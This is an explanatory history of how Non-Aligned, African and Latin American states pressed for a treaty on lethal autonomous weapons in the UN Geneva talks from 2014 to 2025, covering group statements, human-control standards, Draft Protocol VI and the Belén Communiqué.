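# The Non-Aligned Movement, African and Latin American states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2014–2025

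## What were the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and who first asked for a ban?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. An ordinary armed drone falls outside the definition because a remote operator picks the target and fires. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether international law should ban or restrict autonomous weapons. The demand for a treaty has come mostly from developing countries. Many of them spoke through the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a grouping of about 120 mostly developing states, or through the African Group, in which one delegation speaks for all the African states at the UN. Latin American governments also called for a treaty, usually in their own names.

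### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons are set out in protocols, which states join separately. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists five protocols, on non-detectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The parties can add a sixth if they all agree.

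Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have relied heavily on the laser protocol as a precedent. In 1995, the parties to the CCW prohibited the use of lasers meant to blind soldiers before anyone had fully developed them, which showed that states could use the convention to restrict a weapon in advance.

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single state can block a negotiating mandate, the formal decision to negotiate a treaty text rather than only discuss the subject. The UN General Assembly decides by majority. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief when the talks began, wrote in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that this difference clearly mattered to states when they chose the CCW. France gave another reason in 2013, arguing that the CCW would bring together the legal, technical and military expertise, and the governments whose agreement could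 make a rule universal.

The consensus rule still hinders the talks. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that at the November 2026 Review Conference, the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

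### Pakistan's call of May 2013

Governments first debated autonomous weapons outside the CCW, at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May 2013. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had asked every state to declare a national moratorium on these weapons. About two dozen states responded. *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (Wareham, 2013) transcribes their statements from the UN's video recording. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, so she had a stake in how the debate looked, but readers can check her labels against the transcripts.

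Pakistan was the only government that day to call for a ban. Its delegate, Mariam Aftab, put it fairly mildly, saying the international community "should consider a ban on the use" of the weapons. She argued that when one side risks only money and none of its soldiers, the result is no longer war but "one-sided killing". With less to lose, she said, states would also go to war more often, and developing countries would suffer most, as they had in the wars since the end of the Cold War. She pointed to drones as evidence that such a technology is almost impossible to restrict once it is in service. She cited the laser protocol as the model. Pakistan's written text also mentioned developing countries that might have no access to the technology, but Aftab left that out when she spoke.

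Other states had similar worries but did not ask for a ban. Cuba and Sierra Leone backed the moratorium, and Cuba's delegate warned that any place in the world could become a permanent battlefield for states that run no physical risk. Brazil feared breaches of sovereignty and the trivialisation of war, and suggested the CCW as a forum. Egypt called the report an eye-opener and wanted further study.

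Much of this was about drones. Cuba and Iran focused on drone strikes already taking place, while the British and American delegates distinguished drones, which people control, from autonomous weapons. The distinction has some merit. Drones already keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, so the argument about riskless war applies to them as well. A case against autonomous weapons in particular needs a further argument, such as an objection to a machine choosing whom to kill. Several states made that objection a year later.

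### What a group statement proves

Aftab spoke twice that day. She asked for a ban on behalf of Pakistan, but when she spoke for the 56 states of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, she only asked Heyns whether a moratorium would be enough or whether states should start work towards a ban. Argentina, speaking for the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states, voiced their fear of an arms race that would divide states but did not ask for a ban. It first called for one in its own name in December 2016.

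Members of a group at the UN generally agree on a text, one delegation reads it out, and any member may then add its own statement. NAM speaks through a coordinating country, which from 2016 was Venezuela. According to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, Venezuela opened the November 2017 debate for NAM, and then Cuba, Pakistan, India and South Africa, all NAM members, spoke for themselves. The African states also coordinated in Geneva. They held a seminar with the African Union on 27 March 2018 to discuss closer regional collaboration, and the African Group delivered a joint statement on 9 April.

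NAM reaches its positions by consensus too, and a government with doubts can let a text pass without championing it. A group statement is therefore good evidence that no member was prepared to block it, but weaker evidence that every member wants what it calls for. The campaign treated group statements this way. Both groups had called for a binding instrument by April 2018, but in *Report on Activities*, which covers that month's session, Wareham listed only 32 states that wanted new international law and invited governments to confirm the group texts in national statements. India, a founding member of NAM, was not among the 32.

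### From informal meetings to a formal group

At the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, sixteen states supported discussing autonomous weapons in the CCW in October 2013. The CCW's parties agreed to do so the next month, on 15 November. The mandate provided only for one informal four-day meeting of experts "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies", after which the chair would report on his own responsibility. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014) notes that a single objection could have blocked even this limited mandate.

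Eighty-seven states attended the Geneva talks in May 2014. Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban on the first day, and Cuba joined them on the last. The Arms Control Association named the same five.

Ecuador, which spoke first, said it was unacceptable to leave life-and-death decisions to a weapon, and asked who would answer for war crimes. It wanted a protocol against both the design and the use of autonomous weapons. Egypt argued from experience that it is better to ban a weapon before it arrives than after, and proposed a moratorium in the meantime. Cuba doubted that the weapons could comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and thought the money would be better spent for the benefit of humankind. The Holy See feared that the weapons would make war too easy.

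Pakistan had hardened its position. It now explicitly asked for a new protocol, warned of an unchecked arms race and wanted formal negotiations instead of "endless discussions". The idea gaining the most support at the talks was meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how far people must direct a weapon's choice of targets and use of force. Pakistan considered it vague and would not accept it as a substitute for a prohibition.

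Like these five, India was concerned about the gap in military technology between states. It did not ask for a ban, but it wanted any controls to avoid widening that gap or encouraging the use of force merely because one side would lose fewer people.

Attendance rose to 90 states in 2015 and 94 in 2016. At the second meeting, about a dozen states urged the CCW to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a more formal body. The mandate for the third meeting allowed participants to agree on recommendations for the first time, and they recommended the GGE. By then 14 states wanted a ban. The Fifth Review Conference, chaired by Pakistan's ambassador Tehmina Janjua, created the group in December 2016. The decision, quoted in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), describes the GGE as "open-ended", which in UN usage means that any state may take part. Five more Latin American states called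 for a ban during the Review Conference.

The GGE was scheduled to meet in April 2017, but the CCW's president postponed the session and later cancelled it because states had not paid their dues. Brazil, which had paid nothing since 2010, owed most of the debt. It settled its debt later in the year. The group met from 13 to 17 November, and Brazil called for a ban on the opening day.

Wareham's *Report on Activities* counted 86 states at that first session in November 2017; Kane's figure is 84. Amandeep Singh Gill of India took the chair, after the non-aligned states objected to a third Western European in a row. Kane thought him very cautious. Gill wanted states to agree on the problem before anyone discussed solutions, and the outcome was modest. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* records that the group affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that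 states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. The parties then gave the group ten more days of talks in 2018, again under the consensus rule and with no instruction to negotiate.

### The 26 states of April 2018

By the end of the session of April 2018, the campaign counted 26 states in favour of a ban.

| Region | States, with the year of each one's first call |
|---|---|
| Latin America (14) | Ecuador, Cuba (2014); Bolivia (2015); Costa Rica, Mexico, Chile, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Argentina, Venezuela, Guatemala (2016); Brazil (2017); Colombia (2018) |
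| Africa (6) | Egypt (2014); Ghana, Zimbabwe (2015); Algeria (2016); Uganda (2017); Djibouti (2018) |
| Asia and the Middle East (4) | Pakistan (2013); State of Palestine (2015); Iraq (2017); China (2018, use only) |
| Europe (2) | Holy See (2014); Austria (2018) |

More than half the states on the list are Latin American. African states are few compared with the number represented by the African Group's joint statement, and some were not parties to the CCW. At the 2016 Review Conference, Egypt took part as a signatory that had not ratified the treaty, and Ghana and Zimbabwe took part as observers. Such states can speak, but the consensus rule does not require their agreement. South Africa, Sierra Leone and Zambia wanted new law but had not called for a ban.

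On the last day of the session, China said it wanted to negotiate a protocol against the use of fully autonomous weapons. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch, the campaign said that China had confirmed, when asked, that its call covered only use. Such a ban would still allow states to develop, produce and stockpile the weapons. Pakistan's 2013 call also concerned use, but China's demand was much narrower than Ecuador's.

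### The case against a treaty

Governments that resisted a treaty generally accepted that the law limited the use of autonomous weapons. Britain said in 2013 that existing international law was enough to regulate them. That law forbids using any weapon in a way that fails to distinguish soldiers from civilians or causes excessive civilian harm. Canada took a similar position in 2014 but was willing to reconsider if the discussions showed a compelling need. The Czech Republic held that autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal. It rejected the comparison with blinding lasers, the favourite precedent of those who wanted a ban, arguing that nobody yet knew what they would be banning.

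The problem of definitions seems the strongest of the objections. The United States told the Human Rights Council that some weapons in service already met the basic definition in Heyns's report. Its examples were the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot defences, which can fire at incoming missiles under human supervision when there is little time to react. A loosely worded ban would cover them. Norway's *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) suggests one way around this. It says that highly automatic weapons already in use operate within such tight limits of space and time that people keep meaningful control. Spain thought even a moratorium was premature until states had agreed on its scope.

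Some opponents went further and expected autonomy to save lives. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told the 2014 meeting that humans were the weakest point in the chain of decisions leading to an attack, and that well-designed machines could behave more ethically than soldiers. Spain's delegate said that a robot feels no anger, hate or panic, though he granted that it feels no pity either. In 2016 the United States cited greater precision and fewer civilian casualties, and Israel agreed.

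Both this claim and the opposite one, that no machine could ever comply with humanitarian law, were forecasts about weapons that most delegations said did not yet exist. Arkin himself opposed deploying the weapons until they could meet the law's requirements, and he supported a moratorium while states worked on definitions. At the 2017 session Egypt and Sierra Leone challenged an expert who predicted less civilian harm.

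Pakistan responded to the argument that existing law was sufficient by pointing out that states apply that law to new weapons through legal reviews. Each state reviews its own weapons, so the reviews cannot supply a common rule. Several NAM members also found the claim that a ban was premature unconvincing, because the CCW had banned blinding lasers before they were fully developed.

In 2017 France and Germany proposed a compromise that consisted of a political declaration and a code of conduct, neither legally binding. Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed discussing even politically binding measures. In April 2018 those four and France explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law. Kane thought a negotiating mandate was very unlikely. She also expected its opponents to resist moving the subject to the General Assembly, where they could be outvoted.

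## What did the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group ask for?

By April 2018 both groups had asked for a treaty. NAM wanted one that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The African Group wanted a ban on systems outside human control, and a moratorium until states agreed on the ban. But the members of each group differed a good deal among themselves, and few African governments attended the talks to press the demand.

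### NAM's papers of 2017 and 2018

NAM first submitted a paper on "general principles" to the GGE in 2017, according to the documents list of Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Venezuela submitted another paper with the same title on NAM's behalf in March 2018. In that paper, as Wareham quotes it, NAM called for a "legally binding international instrument stipulating prohibitions and regulations".

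This two-tier model suited such a large movement because its wording does not settle which weapons belong in which tier. Cuba could read it as a ban with some rules attached, while a more reluctant member could read it as mostly rules.

The GGE included the proposal, in almost the same words, in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The report lists it beside a political declaration, more discussion of existing law, and the view that no further legal measures were needed, but does not record who supported which option. Ray Acheson, a campaigner, wrote in *New law needed now* (2018) that the "vast majority" of countries wanted to negotiate a treaty. That seems true only if every member of NAM and the African Group counts as a supporter. Wareham had found just 32 states in favour of new law that spring, when 84 attended.

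### The working paper of August 2022

NAM made its fullest case in a working paper dated 9 August 2022 (Non-Aligned Movement, 2022). The paper began by defining an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without the direct control or supervision of a human. Diplomats call selecting and engaging targets a weapon's "critical functions". This definition depends on what the weapon does, not on its technology, so it should not go out of date quickly. The GGE had already noted in 2018 that technical characteristics alone might not be enough to define these weapons.

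NAM's main rule, which it then stated twice, was that people must both directly control and supervise every weapon, autonomous or not, at all times. This rule is stricter than NAM's definition of an autonomous weapon. For example, an air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles automatically while an officer watches probably falls outside the definition because it is supervised. But it arguably breaks the rule because nobody directly controls each shot. The United States had raised this problem in 2013, citing its Aegis and Patriot systems.

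Taken literally, the rule would also leave little for the second tier of the treaty to regulate, since a weapon that obeyed it would hardly be autonomous. NAM probably did not intend this, because it asked for regulations as well as prohibitions, and for more work on distinguishing semi-autonomous weapons from others. Anyone drafting the treaty would still have to decide whether to take the rule literally.

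NAM was more tentative about meaningful human control. It considered the concept a useful approach that did not answer every question, and it wanted states to agree on what such control entails in practice. Later in the same paper, however, it said the discussions must lead to regulations that ensure meaningful human control. States like Pakistan, which had found the term too vague in 2014, could accept this because it came with a separate, firmer rule.

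NAM gave four legal reasons for concern:

- The weapons may strike indiscriminately unless their designers make them able to identify and engage a specific single target.
- They cannot exercise the human judgement that humanitarian law requires in choosing targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions.
- The law places these duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. They cannot transfer them to a machine or a computer program.
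- States must remain responsible for unlawful acts that the weapons cause.

The argument about indiscriminate effects is conditional, and better technology might answer it and could also weaken the claim about judgement. The argument about legal duties is stronger because it would hold even if a machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier, but it does not show that a treaty is necessary. In 2018 the GGE had agreed, with the United States and Russia taking part, that people must stay responsible because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". A government can accept this and still hold that existing law is sufficient, since the commander who uses the weapon already answers for it. To justify a treaty, NAM also had to argue that states could not enforce or interpret the existing rules consistently. Its paper mentions problems of implementation and enforcement but does not develop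 them.

NAM saw an "urgent need" for a legally binding instrument containing prohibitions and regulations, and it wanted the GGE's mandate changed accordingly. Under the existing mandate, the group was to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures by consensus, which left open whether there should be a treaty. NAM said the new mandate "must focus" on a binding instrument. It also listed matters for the group to take into account, including human responsibility, definitions, the risk of an arms race and the technology gap between states.

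NAM also rejected several measures as "a substitute" for a treaty: a political declaration, a code of conduct, national weapons reviews, confidence-building measures (voluntary steps such as sharing information) and a committee of experts. It left room for such measures alongside a treaty. NAM was responding to the Franco-German compromise of 2017, among other proposals.

### A treaty in the forum where opponents could block it

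NAM asked for its treaty "under the Convention", meaning the CCW, whose consensus rule lets any member block a decision. At the GGE debate of 29 August 2018, NAM and the African Group had already called for a negotiating mandate, and the United States and Russia had said they would reject one. Acheson reported that those two also opposed a political declaration. So NAM knowingly sought a treaty that needed the agreement of two states that had already refused to negotiate one, and it had ruled out accepting anything less.

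NAM did not explain the choice in its 2022 paper, but there were reasons for it. The GGE is a CCW body and could hardly recommend a treaty negotiated elsewhere. The group's members had also agreed in 2018 that the CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the subject. And a treaty without the main military powers might not bind the states most likely to use the weapons. In a statement to the CCW's annual meeting that November, the Non-Aligned Movement (2022) added that it wanted every state to join the convention and wanted the convention strengthened.

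Acheson thought governments could instead make a treaty over the objections of powerful states, as they had for landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Campaigners believe that such treaties stigmatise a weapon even among states that do not join. It is unclear whether that would work for autonomous weapons, which may look exactly like other weapons from the outside.

Staying in the CCW brought some progress. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the GGE reached consensus on a text that September. But the Review Conference two months later still produced no mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

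### How NAM's wording changed up to 2025

Venezuela's statement of November 2022 repeated the August demands almost word for word, but left out the definition, the four legal reasons and the rule about direct control at all times. Uganda also left them out when it spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement (2024) at the annual meeting two years later. The only standard of human control that NAM itself demanded in these two statements was "meaningful" control. NAM may simply have shortened its demands, as one would expect in a speech that also had to cover mines and unpaid dues.

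The two speeches show some of NAM's motives that the working paper does not. NAM complained that some leading producers of advanced weapons try to limit simpler ones, such as small arms, which other states want for self-defence. It called this a double standard and said the most sophisticated and destructive weapons should take priority. It also defended every state's right to make, buy and keep conventional arms, and noted that the CCW must balance humanitarian concerns with military utility. For NAM, then, a treaty on autonomous weapons was partly about fairness between strong and weak armies.

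NAM had softened its position slightly by 2024. It no longer said that a new mandate "must focus" on a binding instrument, but asked the GGE to consider the same list of matters "while focusing on" one. It still expected a strengthened mandate. The parties had meanwhile given the GGE the new task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. NAM promised to engage constructively with this task. It also welcomed the GGE's 2023 conclusion that "control" over the weapons is needed to comply with the law, though the conclusion did not use the word "human".

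Uganda spoke for NAM again in October 2025, at the General Assembly's First Committee. In the *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025), NAM repeated the "urgent need" for a binding instrument and urged states to make progress "at the earliest" on the rolling text, the GGE chair's evolving draft. But it did not repeat that the treaty should be made under the CCW or that it should contain prohibitions and regulations, and it said states should examine the weapons "inter alia at the United Nations". One shouldn't read too much into a single paragraph of a very long statement, much of it about nuclear weapons, but the new wording is more compatible with work in the General Assembly than the old wording was.

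In the 2025 statement, the NAM members that are parties to the CCW "have agreed" on the urgent need for a treaty, while NAM as a whole held only that the weapons raise questions that states should thoroughly deliberate. The Geneva texts make the same distinction. In 2022 NAM attributed its position to the leaders of those members, citing the final document of its 2019 summit in Baku, and in 2024 it cited a July 2023 ministerial meeting, also in Baku. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that 120 governments have demanded a treaty through NAM.

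### The African Group's call for a ban

African diplomats prepared for the April 2018 GGE session at a seminar for the African Union's missions in Geneva on 27 March. A research chair in international law at the University of Johannesburg organised the seminar with the African Union and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to ICLA (2018), a law institute at the University of Pretoria. Namibia's ambassador, Sabine Böhlke-Möller, coordinated the seminar with Thompson Chengeta, a lawyer from the research chair. Chengeta also spoke at the April session for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a member of the campaign.

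South Africa delivered the African Group's statement on 9 April. ADR Daily's *Killer Robots are considered weapons of mass destruction* quotes it at length. The group said it was "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" to let machines decide who lives or dies. It also feared that the weapons would leave victims without a remedy because nobody could be held to account.

Most of the argument was about human control. Many states had debated whether to call it "meaningful", "sufficient", "appropriate" or something else, but the African Group thought the name didn't matter. It wanted human control to be a legal standard, not a matter of goodwill, and to be defined by treaties and customary law. It also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war since 1899 that appeals to humanity and public conscience where no treaty covers a case.

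The group cited as an African precedent General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter's right to life, which requires meaningful human control over any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force. It said African states had agreed to this. That somewhat overstates the comment's status, because the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a body of independent experts, adopts such comments as interpretations of the charter.

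The group therefore concluded that states should ban "fully autonomous weapons systems or LAWS that are not under human control" before they come into existence. Until then it wanted a moratorium on developing and manufacturing them, with no limits on peaceful uses of the technology. It joined those recommending a legally binding instrument "at the earliest".

The African Group's demand was stronger than NAM's. NAM did not ask for a moratorium in its 2022 paper, and the African Group did not mention regulations for weapons that stay legal. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because the ban covers only systems outside human control, and its scope therefore depends on how much control is enough. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the same meeting that requiring meaningful human control and prohibiting the weapons were two sides of the same coin.

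How far the statement was the governments' own is open to question, because campaigners had a part in the March seminar, helped to inform the delegates and made similar arguments. But governments chose to deliver the statement, and they did not drop the demand afterwards. Benin spoke for the African Group on 29 August, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted "a group of African states" among those calling for a ban treaty at that session.

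In November 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) welcomed a call by Morocco for a prohibition. At a regional conference in Freetown in April 2024, Sierra Leone's president called for an international legal instrument, according to Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*. Yet in a speech during Sierra Leone's 2024–2025 term on the UN Security Council, the African Union still listed "a comprehensive continental position" among the things to develop, so the African Group's 2018 statement had evidently not become one.

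### How many African states took part

Ten of the African Group's 54 members attended the April 2018 session: Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Senegal, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Togo and Uganda. The United Nations lists twelve for the April and August sessions combined, adding Benin and Zimbabwe. Only nine of the twelve were parties to the CCW and could therefore have blocked a decision.

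Even fewer African states spoke for themselves. The speakers' lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) show four in April (Djibouti, Egypt, Sierra Leone and South Africa) and only South Africa in August. Benin read out the African Group's statement but did not speak on its own behalf.

African states' silence mattered most on 30 and 31 August, when delegates argued over the wording of the GGE's report until after one in the morning. No African state appears on the list of speakers for that debate, while Cuba spoke nine times. A joint statement records a position, but under the consensus rule somebody also has to be there to object when other delegations weaken a sentence.

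The lists don't show why so few came. Shortages of money and staff are a likely reason. Small missions in Geneva follow many negotiations at once, and the GGE's mandate for 2018 referred to the CCW's sponsorship programme as a way to widen participation. For a government with only one or two diplomats to spare, a group statement may be the only practical way to take part. Still, Wareham's list of countries that had spoken about the weapons in any multilateral forum since 2013 includes 14 African states. It should also include Uganda, which called for a ban in 2017.

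### India, Pakistan, Cuba and South Africa

Wareham's lists of May 2018 included Pakistan and Cuba among the states that wanted a ban. South Africa was listed as wanting new international law but not as wanting a ban, although its delegate had read out the African Group's call for one a month earlier. In an article that week, republished by ICLA as *South Africa should lead effort to ban killer robots*, Chengeta praised the group statement and urged the country to take the lead. Wareham did not list India as wanting a ban or new law, or count it among the dozen or so states opposed to new law.

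Gill, who chaired the GGE, was India's ambassador, but his caution as chair is weak evidence of what India wanted. His summary of the April session included the view that new binding rules were "necessary", and listed new international law as one of the options. His draft conclusions of 29 August recommended only another ten days of talks in 2019. Acheson objected that the option with the least support had won. That is a fair criticism of the consensus rule but a weaker one of Gill, because the United States and Russia would have rejected any draft with a negotiating mandate.

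India's delegates gave a reason for caution in 2014, when they said that controls should not widen the gap in military technology between states. A ban can widen that gap if advanced countries keep what they have already built, perhaps under another name, while others have to stop. India has long objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminates in a similar way. Pakistan drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap. It argued that developing countries would be the victims of these weapons, so states should ban them. NAM put the "technology gap amongst States" on its 2022 list without saying which conclusion followed.

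Other members' positions also differed somewhat from the group's. Wareham listed Sri Lanka among the states that wanted new law, yet Acheson thought it also supported the political declaration that France and Germany had proposed. The two positions are compatible if the declaration is a first step, but NAM later insisted that a declaration could not replace a treaty, which suggests that members worried no treaty would follow.

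India's doubts led it to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It still accepted NAM's texts, most likely because they called for a treaty "under the Convention". A treaty made in the CCW would need India's consent, so India could let NAM demand one and still be able to block it.

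## How did Latin American states arrive at the Belén Communiqué?

By April 2018, Latin American governments made up more than half of the 26 states that wanted a ban. Over the next five years they went from calling for a treaty to drafting one. When the CCW's consensus rule stopped them in Geneva, they also began to work outside the convention.

### A mandate about human control

At the GGE's August 2018 session, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW's parties negotiate a binding treaty. Its purpose would be to keep an autonomous weapon's critical functions, selecting and engaging targets, under meaningful human control.

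All three countries had already called for a ban, but their proposal started from what people must keep control of rather than from a list of forbidden machines. Delegations had failed for four years to agree on a definition of the weapons, and this approach let negotiators start without one. Governments that disliked the word "ban" could also support the proposal more easily. But it relied on the idea of human control, which states had still not defined.

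The United States and Russia rejected any negotiating mandate at that session. In November the parties gave the GGE only seven more days of talks, to be held in 2019. States adopted eleven guiding principles that year. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a March 2023 Just Security article by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, describes the principles as the last substantive agreement the CCW talks had produced.

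### Two groups and the Sixth Review Conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years. These conferences can produce new law, as the first did with the laser protocol, so supporters of a treaty prepared carefully for the sixth, in December 2021.

Latin American states worked in two groups that year. Brazil, Chile and Mexico jointly proposed elements for a framework that would lead to a binding instrument. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru and Uruguay joined the Philippines and Sierra Leone in a cross-regional group, for which Sierra Leone spoke. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the group grew from six members to 13 by the end of the year, adding Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Palestine. Because an African state spoke for it and three of its members were Asian, the group was hard to dismiss as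 a Latin American project.

The group had ten members when Human Rights Watch (2021) described its aims shortly before the conference. The group wanted a new CCW protocol that would prohibit both fully autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons designed to attack people. The second prohibition goes further than a rule about human control, because it could cover a weapon designed to attack people even if an operator can stop it.

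The conference ended without a negotiating mandate. The parties told the GGE "to consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols. Docherty and Wareham blame a handful of military powers, above all Russia, for blocking negotiations from 2021 on, and name India and the United States as consistent opponents of a treaty. Both campaign for a treaty, but their account fits what the American and Russian delegations said openly in 2018.

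The result made it difficult to argue that the CCW only needed more time. Supporters had gained members, written proposals and used the convention's most important meeting without changing the outcome. Docherty and Wareham concluded, as Acheson had in 2018, that states should negotiate elsewhere, in an independent process or through the General Assembly. They pointed out that voting had allowed states to finish earlier weapons treaties in 15 months or less. Most Latin American governments were not ready to give up on the Geneva talks, however, and the cross-regional group first tried to achieve what it could under the new mandate.

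### The roadmap and Draft Protocol VI

The group set out its plan in *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (United Nations, 2022). Ten delegations sponsored it: Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, the State of Palestine and Uruguay. They wanted the GGE to record what delegations already agreed on, expand it into a report and then recommend that the parties start negotiations. But the sponsors' outline for the report included a statement that new binding rules were needed, which the opponents denied.

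The roadmap contained a fairly strict test of human control. A weapon would fail if the operator relied on the machine to select and engage targets with lethal force and the machine had not identified those targets before activation. A drone sent to circle an area until it found enemy soldiers would fail. A battery that shoots down incoming missiles might pass, since destroying a missile is arguably not lethal force.

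The sponsors dropped this test from the treaty text, *Draft Protocol VI* (United Nations, 2022). The document lists eleven of them: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Argentina later counted Peru and Palestine as sponsors too.

In the draft, meaningful human control is the degree of human judgement and intervention needed to keep people responsible for decisions about force. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon effectively, intervene in a way that is "either directive or preventive", and abort its operation. An officer who watches an air-defence system and can stop it would probably meet this standard. In a working paper also dated 9 August 2022, NAM demanded direct control as well as supervision at all times. Nigeria and the Philippines, which belong to NAM and sponsored the draft, therefore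 endorsed two quite different standards.

The prohibition covers developing, producing, possessing, acquiring, deploying, transferring and using autonomous weapons, and is much broader than the ban on use that China had supported in 2018. However, it applies only to weapons whose autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control and whose use fails to comply with humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience. The text joins these two conditions with "and", though the drafters may have meant "or". Read literally, it bans very little that is not already unlawful, because a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is illegal to use. The text omits the ban on weapons that attack people, which the group had wanted in December 2021.

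The regulations therefore matter more than the prohibition. States that joined the protocol would have to:

- keep meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomous functions throughout its life, including by being able to deactivate it
- avoid data sets that can perpetuate social biases such as racial and gender bias
- prevent lasting environmental damage
- register and track autonomous weapons so that commanders and manufacturers can be held accountable
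- review new and modified weapons for legality, including those that change through self-learning
- protect the weapons against hacking and keep them from terrorists and other unauthorised users.

The first of these duties closes most of the gap left by the word "and", since a state that must ensure human control over a weapon could hardly field it outside human control. States would find the duty on data very hard to meet if they had to show that a large data set could not perpetuate any bias. The draft relies on national laws, annual reports and consultations for enforcement, with no inspections.

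The group revised the draft in May 2023 to take account of that March's discussions. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2023) lists 14 sponsors by then, including Colombia. Chile and the Dominican Republic joined later. Brazil and Mexico are not on any of these lists, although Mexico and Chile joined most of the group and several European states in a working paper from 23 states (United Nations, 2022). So the governments that most wanted a treaty did not all sponsor the same text.

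### The conference in Belén

Costa Rica's government and the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a Costa Rican non-governmental organisation, hosted a regional conference on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons on 23 and 24 February 2023. Shortly beforehand, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, a vice minister for foreign affairs, told campaigners, "We cannot wait any longer" (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

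The announcement in Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) gives the venue as Belén de Heredia, near San José, though many reports place the conference in San José itself. The communiqué's full name refers to La Ribera de Belén, the part of Belén where the delegates met. Some later documents mistakenly write "Belém", which is a city in Brazil.

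The word "humanitarian" in the conference's title recalled the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Governments held three conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014. The General Assembly later convened talks on a ban treaty, and a Costa Rican ambassador presided over them in 2017. *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023), published by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, draws the same comparison. UNA-UK valued the conference mainly because it moved the discussion out of a forum where a few states could block progress.

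By the usual count, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the communiqué. That would be every independent state in the region, but the number is uncertain. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) gives the figure of 33 but names only 29 regional participants, not including Nicaragua. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) later counted 32. Some governments may have added their support without attending. The safest figure is "more than 30", which Docherty and Wareham use.

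Thirteen other states sent observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Two of them had just offered alternatives to a treaty, neither of which called for new law. On 16 February the United States had proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and the Netherlands had issued a "call to action" that it said 57 countries had endorsed.

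### What the communiqué contains

The states first recognised that emerging technologies "pose concrete challenges to international peace and security" and raise questions about the role of people in war. According to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, they added that assessing the ethical, legal, humanitarian and security implications requires a holistic understanding of how autonomy affects meaningful human control.

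They then referred to the UN Charter, humanitarian law, human rights law and the Martens Clause, which the African Group had also invoked. They did not think existing law was enough, and called on the international community to respond by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework". This puts them at odds with governments that consider existing law sufficient.

The states called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control", both to prevent the further dehumanisation of war and to ensure that individuals are accountable and states responsible. They did not explain how much control is meaningful, although many of them had sponsored a definition six months earlier.

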